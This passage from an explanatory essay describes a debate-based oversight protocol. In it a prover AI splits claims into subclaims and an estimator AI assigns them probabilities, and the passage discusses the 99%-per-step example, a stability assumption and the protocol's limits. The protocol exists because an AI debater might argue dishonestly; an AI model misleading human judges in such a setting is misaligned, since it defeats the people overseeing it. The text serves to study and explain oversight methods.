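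In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a protocol that helps the honest critic. One AI system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. Another, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability of being true, without having to refute any of them. The prover then picks one and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. The two repeat the process on that claim until they reach one that a person can judge.

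In the argument with 100 steps, the estimator can give every step a probability of 99%. The prover may challenge any of these estimates as too low, but they are fair, so the estimator loses little on average. If the errors are independent, the probability that all 100 steps hold is only about 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. The judge can see that the argument doesn't establish its conclusion, although nobody has found the mistake. The estimator can thus use a hunch about where an argument is weak, provided it can express the hunch as a number.

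Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, an honest debater can win using about as much computation as its opponent. The most important assumption is stability, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the supporting claims don't overturn the conclusion. The theorem is about idealised debaters, so it doesn't show how trained models would behave.

It also helps only the honest estimator, which may rely on a hunch. An honest prover must still find smaller claims that support its conclusion, and enough of them that small errors don't overturn it. The retina model would have to supply hundreds of faint cues and a defensible weight for each. The nurse Darlene was in a better position because she could follow up her first impression and find a few clear signs to report to the doctor.
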